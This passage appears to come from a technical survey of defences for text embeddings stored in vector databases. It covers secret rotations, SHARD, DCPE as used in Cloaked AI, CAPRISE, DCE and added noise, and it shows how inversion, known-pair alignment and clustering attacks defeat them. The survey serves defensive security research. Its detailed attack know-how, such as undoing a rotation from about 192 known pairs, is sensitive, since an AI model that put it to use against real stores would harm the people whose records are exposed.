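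### Why the ranking stays exact

In many dimensions, a rotation is multiplication by a matrix R whose columns have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. (This definition also admits mirror images, which work equally well.) For any query q and document d,

(Rq) · (Rd) = q · d

Unlike BioHashing, which keeps only one bit of each result, a rotation keeps every number, so it loses no accuracy.

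In two dimensions, a rotation of about 53 degrees moves (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). The table applies this rotation to the doctor's search for "trouble breathing at night".

| Text | Original | Rotated | Similarity to the rotated query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: trouble breathing at night | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) | |
| Wakes up short of breath | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.96 |
| Sleeps badly, new baby at home | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
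| Asthma, inhaler renewed | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |
| Sprained ankle | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.60 |

The rotation leaves the similarities unchanged. The asthma note now has the numbers (0.6, 0.8), which were the query's before the rotation. A thief who ran an ordinary inversion model on this record would get a text about trouble breathing at night, with no mention of asthma.

*Ghost Vectors* (2026), a study of embeddings that stay in storage after a database marks them as deleted, measured this effect by rotating 500 embeddings with a random matrix and running vec2text on the result. The ROUGE-L score was 7.3 out of 100, compared with 20.7 for unprotected embeddings. Reversing the rotation with the key raised the score to 21.5. The defence therefore depends entirely on keeping the key away from the thief, and storing it in the server's configuration files does not do that.

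### What a rotated store still shows

The equation above holds for any two vectors, so a thief without the key can compute the exact similarity between any two documents in the store. These similarities reveal which documents are near-duplicates and the number and size of the clusters. A thief who recognises one document in a cluster has a good idea what the others are about.

Compressing the rotated vectors hides only part of this. The earlier design that Kurilenko audited publishes a compressed copy of 48 bytes per document so that the client can choose candidates itself. Kurilenko identified 67% of each document's ten nearest neighbours in a sample of 20,000 using only this copy.

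A rotation also preserves the length of each vector, which can identify the original embedding unless all embeddings have length 1. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives an extreme example from a different setting, where a user rotates the embeddings of single tokens before sending them to a server that runs a language model. Almost every token's embedding has a different length, so the server could recover nearly all the tokens by matching lengths, unless the user had first retrained the table of token embeddings.

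### Working out the rotation from known pairs

In two dimensions, one pair of original and rotated embeddings is enough to reveal the rotation. A thief who knows that the ankle note's original embedding was (−1, 0) and sees it stored as (−0.6, −0.8) can work out the 53-degree rotation and reverse it for every other note.

With more dimensions the thief needs more pairs, because each pair shows only where the rotation sends one direction. A rotation of 192-number embeddings has 18,336 free parameters, far too many to guess. The first pair fixes 191 of them, the second another 190, and so on, so about 192 pairs are enough. Finding the rotation that best fits a set of pairs is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966. With fewer pairs, Schönemann's solution gives a partly correct rotation.

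Kurilenko tested this on the earlier design, using a small open encoder, e5-small. The design shortens the embedding from 384 numbers to 192, then rotates it. In the first test, the thief had to find each document's original embedding among 10,000. In the second, the thief used the rotation to recover text by looking for the paragraph closest to each stolen vector in a reference corpus of 100,500, which included the 500 paragraphs to be identified. The table gives averages over five random rotations.

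| Known pairs | Cosine similarity of the recovered embedding to the original | Right document first among 10,000 | Right paragraph first among 100,500 | Right paragraph in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kurilenko describes exact recovery as needing about half as many pairs as the encoder has dimensions. The design had already discarded half of the dimensions, so 192 pairs is one for each dimension that remained.

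The thief doesn't need to recover the embeddings exactly. With 50 pairs, the recovered embeddings had an average similarity of only 0.38 to the originals, but that was often enough to single out the right paragraph, because unrelated vectors in 192 dimensions are usually nearly at right angles. Fifty pairs is also a small number for a company whose index includes its own press releases or web pages. Since the same rotation applies to every embedding, a pair from any document helps the thief recover the rest of the store.

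The lookup works only if the stolen text is in the reference corpus. When Kurilenko removed the 500 paragraphs from the corpus, the closest remaining paragraph had a word overlap of only 0.03 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 100 pairs. Word overlap misses paragraphs that cover the same subject in other words, so this test can't rule out a leak of the content. Kurilenko also ran vec2text on the realigned embeddings and recovered no exact text, but vec2text did almost as badly on the unprotected embeddings, so this result isn't evidence of protection.

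Other designs share this weakness. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) largely undid three published schemes, including the rotation-based Trans-RAG, using only 200 to 400 pairs.

### A separate key for each region

SHARD, Kurilenko's own design, uses many rotations so that a known pair helps an attacker with only part of the store. It first subtracts the collection's average embedding from each document's embedding. It then changes to new coordinates, ordered by how much the documents differ along them, and splits each embedding into a prefix and a residual. SHARD stores the prefix, typically the first quarter of the numbers, without rotating it. It groups documents with similar prefixes into cells and gives each cell its own secret rotation for the residuals.

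To search, the client uses the prefixes to choose a shortlist of candidates. It then rotates the query's residual once for every cell in which it has a candidate and sends the results to the server in encrypted form. Within a cell, the query and the documents have the same rotation, which cancels out as before. If u stands for the prefix and r for the residual, the score is

score = u_q · u_d + r_q · r_d

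This score equals the original inner product minus an amount that depends only on the query, so the order of the documents doesn't change. An earlier version also subtracted the average from the query, which shifted each document's score by a different amount and lowered nDCG@10 by up to 0.08. With the error fixed, SHARD's nDCG@10 was within 0.009 of the unprotected result in all ten tests, which covered two encoders, three English collections, and Swahili and Bengali. The remaining loss comes from relevant documents that miss the shortlist. The design that discards half the numbers lost up to 0.053 in the same tests.

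To measure the benefit of separate keys, Kurilenko leaked random pairs from a collection of 100,000 documents. The thief had to match each stolen residual to the right one among 10,000 candidates. The table shows the smallest tested number of leaked pairs that let the thief match at least 90% of the residuals correctly.

| Cells | Leaked pairs in total | Average number in the target's cell | Right record first |
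|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32.0 | 98.8% |
| 16 | 512 | 35.8 | 93.9% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 34.8 | 95.3% |
| 256 | 8,192 | 33.7 | 96.1% |

The total grows with the number of cells because random leaks spread across them. But a thief who wants one document needs only about 34 pairs from its cell, however many cells there are. More cells also add work for the client, which had to prepare about 30 rotated queries for each search with 256 cells and a shortlist of 200.

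An earlier draft of the paper assumed that an attack on a cell would fail until the thief had 288 pairs from it, one for each number in the residual. The July 2026 version withdraws this claim. From a smaller number of pairs, the thief recovers the part of each residual that lies in the directions those pairs cover. If the residuals spread evenly over all directions, s pairs out of d dimensions would give a similarity to the original of

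√(s/d)

For 32 pairs and 288 dimensions, this is 0.33. The measured value was 0.36, which was enough to find the right record almost every time.

### How much text SHARD protects

Kurilenko also tested whether SHARD prevents inversion, using the published vec2text models for GTR-base, whose embeddings have 768 numbers. The test used 12 news passages for each of two prefix lengths, 192 and 384 numbers. The attacker knew the collection's average and the new coordinates, which SHARD would normally keep secret, and lacked only the cell's key. The table gives the token F1 of the recovered text.

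| What the attacker used | Prefix of 192 | Prefix of 384 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original embedding | .670 | .661 | .665 |
| Prefix and residual, without the key | .152 | .331 | .242 |
| Prefix alone | .330 | .536 | .433 |
| Prefix and residual, with the key estimated from 8 pairs | .343 | .557 | .450 |

The headline drop from .665 to .242 exaggerates the protection, because the attacker in that test fed the scrambled residual into the inversion model along with the prefix. Leaving the residual out raised the score to .433. A sensible attacker would do that, so the fairer comparison is .665 with .433. Eight pairs then added little to the score. In all three attacks on the protected data, the longer prefix leaked more text, although it also produces a better shortlist.

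Another test used invented records containing names, email addresses and phone numbers. The attacker recovered 79% of the names from the unprotected embeddings, 46% from the protected ones without the key, and 71% from the protected ones with eight pairs. The attacker recovered none of the 48 email addresses or 34 phone numbers, even from the unprotected embeddings, so the test doesn't show that SHARD protects those details.

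SHARD also hides only some of the neighbour structure. In a collection of 100,000 documents, the prefixes alone revealed 55% of each document's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 76% for the earlier design's rotated store. Within a cell, the server can still compute the exact similarity of any two residuals.

The unrotated prefix is also enough to look up the stolen text in a reference corpus. Kurilenko concludes that a thief whose corpus contains the stolen text doesn't need to recover any key. An earlier variant rotated the prefix too, but a thief with 200 known pairs could still find the right document among 100,000 in 99.5% of cases.

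### Recognising a re-keyed store

New keys help after a breach only if nobody can match the new records to the old ones. To test whether such matching is possible, Kurilenko made two copies of the same 10,000 embeddings with independent keys, shuffled the rows and removed the document identifiers. The table shows how often each method matched a record in one copy to the same record in the other, both with 64 cells and with a separate key for every document.

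| Method of matching | One key per cell | One key per document |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the rotated residuals directly | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Comparing the lengths of the residuals | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Comparing each record's similarities to the others in its cell | 99.9% | Not possible |
| Comparing the prefixes | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The first method does no better than chance. An earlier version of the paper relied on it to claim that the copies were unlinkable. The designers of Index-of-Max hashing had made the same mistake. The other methods use properties that a rotation leaves unchanged. A whole embedding usually has length 1, but the residual's length depends on how much of the embedding went into the prefix. This length varies from document to document but stays the same under every key.

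Real collections also change between keys, so Kurilenko repeated the test with two copies that shared only 25% to 90% of their documents. Matching by similarities within a cell became much weaker, finding only about 13% of the shared documents at 25% overlap. Matching by prefixes and lengths still found at least 99.96% of them. Storing the residuals as 8-bit numbers blurred the lengths but did not affect the prefixes. At 50% overlap, it lowered the success of length matching to between 45% and 55%.

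The shared documents had identical embeddings in both copies, so the test doesn't cover edited texts or a change of encoder. It does cover an operator who only replaces the keys. In that case, a thief with both copies could apply everything learned from the first to the second. Kurilenko therefore does not claim that SHARD provides unlinkability or cancelable templates. He also found that random noise ruined search before it prevented linking.

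Kurilenko suggests replacing the rotations with transforms that treat documents and queries differently. These would keep the scores between a query and the documents but change the lengths of the embeddings and the similarities among documents. The proposal is untested.

### Alignment with very few pairs

Kurilenko's thief knew which encoder had produced the store. In *ALGEN*, the attacker uses a different encoder from the victim's. The attacker first trains a text generator on 150,000 public texts and their embeddings from the attacker's own encoder. Training takes about three hours on one graphics processor. The attacker then uses the leaked pairs to fit a linear map from the victim's embeddings to their own, and passes the mapped embeddings to the generator. Fitting the map takes a single calculation, and the same generator works for any victim encoder.

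With one leaked pair, the attack scored a ROUGE-L of about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. With 30 pairs it scored above 20, and with 1,000 pairs it scored between 38 and 46 across six encoders, including two commercial ones from OpenAI. The generator scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, which needed no mapping, so with 1,000 pairs the generator limited the results more than the alignment did.

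Texts recovered at these scores convey the general content of the original but get many details wrong. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the names, dates and numbers in the recovered texts matched the originals with an F1 of 22 out of 100. Product names scored highest, at 53. Results fell by about a quarter when the generator had learned from a different kind of text. They fell further across languages, although part of that drop came from the scoring. For example, an attack trained on English turned a French definition of an organic compound containing only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon", which shares no word order with the French but is still useful to an English-speaking attacker.

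Besides different encoders, ALGEN tests two secret transforms as defences. One shuffles the numbers in every embedding in the same secret order, which is a special case of a rotation. The other, a watermarking method called WET, multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix. For text-embedding-ada-002, shuffling lowered ROUGE-L from 38.2 to 33.9 and WET lowered it to 31.7, while random vectors scored 12.4.

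Neither result is much of a defence. A fitted linear map accounts for both the secret shuffle and the difference between the encoders, so in theory the shuffle should have no effect. The alignment reached a similarity of 0.94 with and without the shuffle. The few points lost probably reflect variation between runs.

### Alignment with no pairs

The vec2vec method from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* needs no pairs and no access to the victim's encoder. The attacker starts with a large set of stolen embeddings, embeds unrelated texts with their own encoder, and trains neural networks to translate between the two sets. The training rewards translations that look like real embeddings from the other set, recover the original embeddings when translated back, and preserve the similarities between texts.

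The researchers trained each translator on a million embeddings from each encoder, all from passages in the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. They then translated embeddings of new passages and looked for the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings from the other encoder. The nearest one belonged to the same passage 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoders. For one pair of encoders, they also tried fewer stolen embeddings. The translation was right 81% of the time with 50,000 embeddings and 1% of the time with 10,000, so the attack may fail on a small store.

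To recover text, the researchers ran the ZSInvert attack on translated embeddings of 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of encoders, a language model judged that 80% of the reconstructions leaked at least some information about the original. This is a lenient test, because a reconstruction can leak some information without recovering the text accurately. For example, an email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement.

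Medical records were harder because they differ greatly from the training texts. Between unrelated encoders, translation found the right record among 8,192 in only 1% to 60% of cases. The researchers also guessed ten of 2,673 disease descriptions for each record. At least one guess was correct for 9% to 36% of the records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. Translation to and from CLIP, an encoder for both images and text, failed almost completely for two of the five text encoders.

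Training was also slow and unreliable. Each translator took one to seven days to train on a graphics processor. Within the time allowed, 14 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy for two related encoders, but only 3 of 15 did for two unrelated ones.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) avoids most of these drawbacks. The method finds clusters in each set of embeddings and pairs them across the sets by comparing how similar the clusters within each set are to one another. It then fits a linear map to these rough matches and refines it. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and used about 26,000 embeddings from each encoder, with no text in common. The correct match ranked first among 8,192 candidates in 96% to 100% of cases. The only failures reported were with one pair of encoders, where the method sometimes settled on a poorer map that was right about 90% of the time. Both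 sets again came from the same collection, and Dar did not try to recover any text or test the method on unfamiliar subjects.

The vec2vec and mini-vec2vec papers test their methods only on different encoders, never on a deliberately rotated store, and Kurilenko lists such attacks as untested against the single rotation. This lack of testing is not reassuring, because mini-vec2vec looks for a map that is close to a rotation and relies on clusters and similarities that a secret rotation preserves.

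## Distance-comparison-preserving encryption

A rotation keeps every distance exact. *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption* (Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving up some of that precision for security. Large vector databases already use approximate search, which misses a few of the nearest neighbours in order to run faster, so a little more error should do little harm. The paper's scheme, distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE), adds random noise to each embedding but limits how much the noise can change the ranking.

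### Scale and perturb

The definition uses a margin, β. An encryption function f preserves distance comparisons up to β if, for any vectors o, p and q,

if |o − q| < |p − q| − β, then |f(o) − f(q)| < |f(p) − f(q)|

If document o is closer to the query q than document p is by more than β, o stays closer after encryption. If the gap is smaller, encryption may reverse their order.

The construction that Fuchsbauer and colleagues call Scale-And-Perturb has two steps:

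f(p) = s · p + λ, with |λ| at most sβ/4

The scaling factor s is a secret number, the same for every vector. The noise λ is a random vector drawn uniformly from a ball of radius sβ/4, with a new one for each encryption. The system computes the noise from a secret key and a random value that it stores with the vector. Anyone with the key can recompute the noise, subtract it and divide by s to recover the original embedding.

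The radius follows from the definition. Noise on two points changes the distance between them by at most sβ/2. A comparison involves two distances, whose errors can have opposite signs, so the total error is at most sβ, which is the margin β after scaling.

In the example of the doctor searching for "trouble breathing at night", the distances from the query to the four notes are 0.28, 0.63, 0.89 and 1.79. With β = 0.3, the note on waking up short of breath must stay first, because it is 0.35 closer to the query than the next note. The notes on the new baby and on asthma may swap places, because their distances to the query differ by only 0.26.

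Search usually works much better than this guarantee suggests. In hundreds of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the line between any two vectors, so it lengthens all distances by similar amounts and rarely changes their order. Unfortunately, it just as rarely changes the order of distances between stored documents, which search doesn't need.

### What the proofs cover

Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove a property they call real-or-replaced indistinguishability, which concerns whether an attacker can tell the encryption of a real record from that of a replacement. This property rules out a form of membership inference, which means trying to find out whether a particular record is in the collection.

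They also analyse how hard it is to recover an original vector when all vectors are drawn independently from one multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Under that assumption, the scheme resists attacks that match common encrypted values to common originals, the main attack on encryption that preserves a property of the data. Combining the two results, they calculate a higher security level, in bits, than for order-preserving encryption, an older method that keeps encrypted numbers in the same order as the originals.

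Text embeddings don't fit the assumption well, because a real collection contains clusters of documents on the same subject and often near-duplicates. Fuchsbauer and colleagues suggest normalising the data before encryption and shuffling it, which strengthens the scheme.

The scheme exposes approximate distances by design. Anyone who steals the store can compute which documents lie close together, and the scaling factor doesn't prevent this because it stretches all distances equally. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DCPE as proven secure against attackers with known pairs. But security definitions of this kind don't count what the scheme openly reveals as a breach, so such a proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the approximate distances.

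### Cloaked AI

In July 2023, IronCore Labs announced a beta version of Cloaked AI, promising that customers could use encrypted embeddings "without loss of functionality" (IronCore Labs, 2023). But according to the company's documentation, *Impact on Search Accuracy*, the encryption affects the relevance of search results by design.

IronCore Labs' *How It Works* describes the product as an implementation of DCPE. The product scales each embedding, adds the keyed noise and then shuffles the numbers into a secret order. Each segment of the data, such as one customer's embeddings in an online service, has its own secrets, which all embeddings in the segment share. The operator sets the amount of noise with an "approximation factor". A larger factor makes the original harder to guess but the search less accurate. The company offers to help customers choose a factor for their encoder.

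The product works with ordinary vector databases because an encrypted embedding is still a list of numbers of the same length. Encrypting the same embedding twice gives different results. In an example from IronCore Labs, 0.231 became about −13.7 million the first time and 19.8 million the second.

The company tested the product with GEIA, an attack that reconstructs a sentence from its embedding. IronCore Labs' *Embedding attacks* reports that the noise severely degraded the output and that the shuffle made the attack basically useless. But the attack model was trained only on unencrypted embeddings. Any secret reordering defeats such a model, as does an unknown rotation, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the encryption.

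In *Vector Encryption, AI, and the Slow Pace of Standards*, an article on the company's website, Walsh acknowledges that DCPE reveals which vectors are near which and is weak against an attacker who can collect many texts together with their embeddings encrypted under one key. The attacker can use these pairs to train a model that roughly inverts other embeddings encrypted under that key, though less accurately than with unencrypted embeddings. Walsh considers this a reasonable trade-off because the attacker would need some way to use the key, and companies guard their keys closely in dedicated key-management services or hardware. The main alternative, fully homomorphic encryption, requires specialised database servers and is too slow for most uses. Walsh also notes that the American standards agency NIST has no standard for this kind of encryption and may never produce one.

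However, an attacker may be able to collect pairs without the key by recognising public documents in the store. Walsh's argument therefore depends on how many pairs the attacker needs.

### Three schemes against known pairs

Nouyep and colleagues measured the number of pairs for IronCore's implementation of DCPE and two other published schemes. All three can separate groups of documents with different access rights within one shared database. The company's trusted server holds a key for each group and transforms every query with the key of the user's group. Documents from other groups then score too low to appear in the results.

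Trans-RAG gives each group its own secret rotation, adds a little noise and slightly compresses the large values in each vector. Keyed dimension augmentation applies one rotation to all documents and then adds extra coordinates, called an anchor, that differ between groups.

The anchor separates groups if it is long enough. Before rescaling, if the embeddings have length 1, the anchors have length M, and the anchors of different groups are at right angles, two documents in the same group score cos + M², where cos is their original similarity. Two documents in different groups score cos, because their anchors contribute nothing. Scores within a group are at least M² − 1 and scores across groups are at most 1, so any M² above 2 ranks every permitted document ahead of every forbidden one.

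An anchor that is too large ruins the search. The published code sets M to a billion, which suits databases that compare Euclidean distances. In a database that uses cosine similarity, rescaling divides the differences between documents by about 10¹⁸, which makes them too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to resolve, and recall@10 fell to 0.02. With M = 1,000, it stayed at 0.98 or higher.

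Nouyep and colleagues tested how well the three schemes separated groups, using 3,600 medical answers divided evenly among nine groups. Without protection, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of the results were forbidden. With any of the schemes, no results were forbidden.

To test confidentiality, Nouyep and colleagues assumed an attacker who belongs to one group and colludes with the database host to obtain known pairs from another. The attacker fits a linear map to the pairs by least squares, a method closely related to the one for undoing a single rotation, and uses it to estimate the original embeddings. The researchers then searched with 300 new queries and counted how many of the correct top-10 results the estimates reproduced. The target group had 3,500 stored embeddings.

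The table gives the number of pairs the attacker needed to reproduce at least 80% of those results. "Forging" means constructing a query that the other group's documents match as if it were genuine. The search column shows how many of the unprotected top-10 results the protected store still returned.

| Scheme | Numbers per embedding | Search results kept | Pairs to recover embeddings | Best recovery with many pairs | Pairs to forge queries |
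|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 384 | 100% | 300 | 100% | – |
| Trans-RAG | 384 | 93% | 300 | 86% | 500 |
| Trans-RAG | 768 | 95% | 300 | 93% | 1,000 |
| Trans-RAG | 1,024 | 91% | 400 | 87% | 1,800 |
| Dimension augmentation | 384 | 100% | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Dimension augmentation | 768 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Dimension augmentation | 1,024 | 100% | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| DCPE (IronCore) | 384 | 97% | 300 | 90% | 500 |
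| DCPE (IronCore) | 768 | 97% | 300 | 92% | 1,000 |
| DCPE (IronCore) | 1,024 | 96% | 400 | 91% | 1,200 |

DCPE kept 96% to 97% of the search results, but an attacker with 300 to 400 pairs could undo most of its protection. Without any protection, the attacker also needed 300 pairs to learn that the stored embeddings were the originals. The encryption therefore added little or nothing to the number of pairs the attacker needed.

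Larger embeddings don't add much protection because most of their dimensions carry little information. In the three encoders, 90% of the variation lay in 159, 182 and 291 directions, so the attacker needs only enough pairs to cover those.

The noise in DCPE and Trans-RAG limits how precisely the attacker can recover an embedding, but it doesn't make the map harder to learn, since it differs from pair to pair and largely averages out. The noise on the target itself remains, which explains why recovery levelled off at about 90%. Combining Trans-RAG with dimension augmentation added no protection either. The attacker needed 200 to 400 pairs for recovery, and the same number for forgery as against Trans-RAG alone.

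### Forged queries and visible groups

Forging a query is harder than recovering an embedding, because the forged query has to retrieve the right neighbours from among the genuine protected vectors. For Trans-RAG and DCPE, the number of pairs an attacker needs rises with the length of the embedding, from 500 to between 1,200 and 1,800. Dimension augmentation is weaker because all groups share a rotation. Attackers can learn the rotation from documents in their own group, and then need only one pair from the target group to find that group's anchor.

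The attacker also needs a way to submit the forged query, and in normal operation every query goes through the trusted server. Nouyep and colleagues therefore suggest that the trusted server authenticate queries before they reach the database. They also suggest changing keys regularly to limit the pairs available for each key, but they tested neither measure.

Another weakness requires no pairs. The host can run an ordinary clustering program on the stored vectors to sort them by group. Nouyep and colleagues scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering scored 0.97 to 1.00 on DCPE, 1.00 on the other schemes, and about 0.001 on unprotected embeddings. The schemes cause this leak because text embeddings concentrate around a common average rather than spreading evenly around the origin, and each group's key moves that average to a different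 place.

IronCore presents the same effect as an advantage because the separate shuffles move similar documents from different customers into different regions. This stops a thief from comparing documents across customers, but it also reveals which records belong to the same customer, which matters if the database doesn't already store that information openly.

The pair counts depend on the strong assumption that an attacker has known pairs, which the database host normally doesn't. Nouyep and colleagues describe their attack as a test of what protection remains once someone has obtained them. Each count comes from a single sample of pairs, tested in steps of 100 or more, so a difference between 200 and 300 means little. The study measured search results, not recovered text. It reports one noise setting per scheme and encoder, so it can't show how much a higher approximation factor would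 help.

Nouyep and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, none of the implementations they tested is part of a commercial product. That is hard to reconcile with their own reference for the DCPE code, which lists IronCore's software kit and the documentation for Cloaked AI.

### Hiding distances between documents

A search needs only the distances between a query and the documents, but DCPE also reveals the distances between documents. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to hide the latter with a variant called CAPRISE, described in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*. DCPE adds noise of up to sβ/4 to each query and document, while CAPRISE adds up to sβ/8 to queries and 3sβ/8 to documents. The maximum total noise for a query and a document is the same, so the guarantee for searches doesn't change, but there is now more noise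 between two documents.

CAPRISE offers only modest extra protection over DCPE. Its noise can change the distance between two documents by up to 3sβ/4, so a comparison of two such distances can be off by up to twice that. Comparisons are still guaranteed to be correct when the true distances differ by more than 1.5β, compared with β in DCPE. Ye and colleagues prove that comparisons with smaller gaps can reverse, but this does not show that the order is hidden. When they ranked the stored vectors by distance from a randomly chosen one, CAPRISE's rankings matched the true ones less often than DCPE's did.

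Ye and colleagues also ran vec2text on the encrypted embeddings, with GTR-base as the encoder, s = 3 and β = 0.2. The BLEU score fell from 83.0 to 12.4, but the token F1 fell only from 95 to 49, so about half of the words were still recovered, although many of these may be common words. With these settings, the noise moves a document's embedding by at most 0.075 before scaling, which is 7.5% of the length of a unit-length embedding. Vec2text is very sensitive to small errors, so its failure is weak evidence about attacks that need only a rough match. They did not test attacks that use a reference corpus or known pairs, and CAPRISE has no secret shuffle.

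To stop the server from recognising repeated queries, the client adds further random noise to each query before encrypting it. The client then has to download more candidates, decrypt them and rank them itself. With 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers, finding the true top 10 required fetching 108 candidates at the lower noise level and 571 at the higher one. For embeddings of 1,536 numbers, the figures were 245 and 1,492.

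CAPRISE encrypts 2,339 embeddings per second, about nine times as many as a system that protects queries with homomorphic encryption. But β needs calibrating for each collection and encoder, and Ye and colleagues leave automatic calibration to future work.

### Revealing only which document is closer

Another approach lets the server learn which of two documents is closer to the query, but not the distances. Liu and colleagues developed a version called distance comparison encryption (DCE) in response to the failure of an older method, asymmetric scalar-product-preserving encryption (ASPE). ASPE multiplies documents by a secret matrix and queries by its inverse. The two matrices cancel, so the server gets exact similarities between queries and documents but not between two documents. Kurilenko's untested suggestion for improving SHARD, to transform documents and queries differently, has the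 same aim.

ASPE is insecure if an attacker knows some document embeddings and their encrypted versions. Each known document gives the attacker one equation for the unknown numbers in a query, so d + 2 documents are enough to solve for a query with d numbers. The attacker can then use d + 2 recovered queries to solve for any other document. Later versions of ASPE disguised the distances, but Liu and colleagues proved that this doesn't stop the attack. An attacker can undo an exponential or a logarithm directly. Squaring only raises the number of known documents needed, from 770 to about 297,000 for embeddings of 768 numbers.

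DCE combines two encrypted documents, o and p, with an encrypted query, q, in a calculation that gives

Z = 2 · r(o) · r(p) · r(q) · (|o − q|² − |p − q|²)

Each document and query has its own secret positive random number r. Because all three r values are positive, Z is negative exactly when o is closer, while its size depends on those secret values. Unlike in DCPE, the comparison is always correct.

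A comparison takes about four times as much arithmetic as computing an ordinary distance. For embeddings of 768 numbers, that is 3,104 multiplications, compared with about 38 million for an earlier scheme that also reveals only the result of each comparison. An encrypted document takes slightly more than eight times the space of the original.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows some of the documents learns nothing beyond the results of the comparisons. Their proof relies on the construction's many random numbers, which they say make everything the server sees look random. It doesn't tie the scheme's security to a problem that cryptographers already believe to be hard, so it is weaker evidence than the name of the security definition suggests. The comparisons also reveal a lot, because the server can compare any two documents for any query it receives and so rank the whole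 collection exactly.

Comparing every document would be too slow, so the complete system also stores a DCPE copy of each embedding. The data owner uses these copies to build a graph that links similar documents, and uploads it. The server searches the graph for candidates and uses DCE only to rank them. The system is up to 1,000 times as fast as earlier private search methods at similar accuracy. But the DCPE copies reveal the approximate distances that DCE was meant to hide.

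Liu and colleagues set the noise in those copies so that searching them alone finds about half of the true nearest neighbours. They conclude that an attacker has only a 50% chance of guessing a true neighbour. In a collection of a million vectors, a random guess has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the ten nearest neighbours, so 50% is a large leak.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, use the same pair of schemes for searches restricted to a range, such as products within a price bracket. They do not claim a new security proof for the complete system, and they warn that encrypted search may unavoidably reveal the structure of the index, which records a search touches and the results of comparisons. Knowing which records a search touches can be revealing by itself. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026),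 in *More Than You Expect!*, inferred the subject categories of documents in a DCPE-encrypted database by observing which documents it returned together.

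## Added noise and trained filters

DCPE's noise depends on a secret key, and an attacker with a few hundred known pairs can undo most of the transform around it. In a simpler defence, which needs no key, the operator adds random noise to each embedding and keeps no record of it. Morris and colleagues proposed this in their 2023 paper on vec2text, the attack that embeds its own guesses and corrects them. They added normally distributed noise to every number in an embedding and tested standard deviations (σ) from 0.001 to 1 on 15 BEIR collections. Noise with σ = 0.01 severely weakened the attack and barely affected search.

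### Light noise and rounding

A GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers. If its length is 1, a typical number is about 0.036, so noise of 0.01 is a noticeable disturbance. All 768 disturbances together move the embedding by about

σ√d = 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28

The similarity between the embedding and a query changes much less, typically by 0.01, because only the part of the noise that points along the query affects it. In the doctor's search example, the closest two similarities are 0.16 apart, so this noise would almost never change the order of the notes.

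Vec2text needs more precision. In the example of the painter Nabo Gass, its second guess already had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, or a distance of 0.14. The noise is twice as large, so the attacker can no longer tell whether the next correction is an improvement.

Light noise hardly hinders a reference corpus attack, which doesn't need such precision. The right candidate scores close to 1, give or take 0.01, and a different text that would have scored 0.9 without noise still scores about 0.9.

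Seputis and colleagues repeated the noise experiment on five of the BEIR collections and also found the best balance at 0.01. They caution that the operator must tune the noise strength, because too much noise damages search.

They then tested rounding, or quantisation, which has no adjustable strength. It stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 32. One version divides the range from zero to the embedding's largest number into 127 steps and rounds every number to the nearest step. For the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a step is 0.8/127, so 0.8 stays exact and 0.6 becomes 0.598. The table gives this version's results. A second version, which spreads 255 steps between the smallest and largest numbers, performed almost identically.

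| Collection | nDCG@10, exact | nDCG@10, rounded | BLEU of recovered text, exact | BLEU of recovered text, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

The fall in BLEU is surprisingly large for such a small change. If the largest number in an embedding is 0.15, rounding moves each number by at most 0.0006, far less than the noise does. Rounding probably did not destroy most of the information about the text. More likely, the released attack models, which were trained only on exact embeddings, are sensitive to small changes in their input.

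Seputis and colleagues did not retrain those models. They warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded embeddings or try to remove the error. The attacker could also round the embedding of each guess before comparing it with the target, which takes no training.

### Removing the noise first

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) presents DAEI, an attack on noisy embeddings. The attacker can send any text to the encoder, but the service adds fresh noise with σ = 0.01 to every embedding it returns. The attacker knows that the noise is normally distributed and knows σ. If σ were secret, the attacker could estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times.

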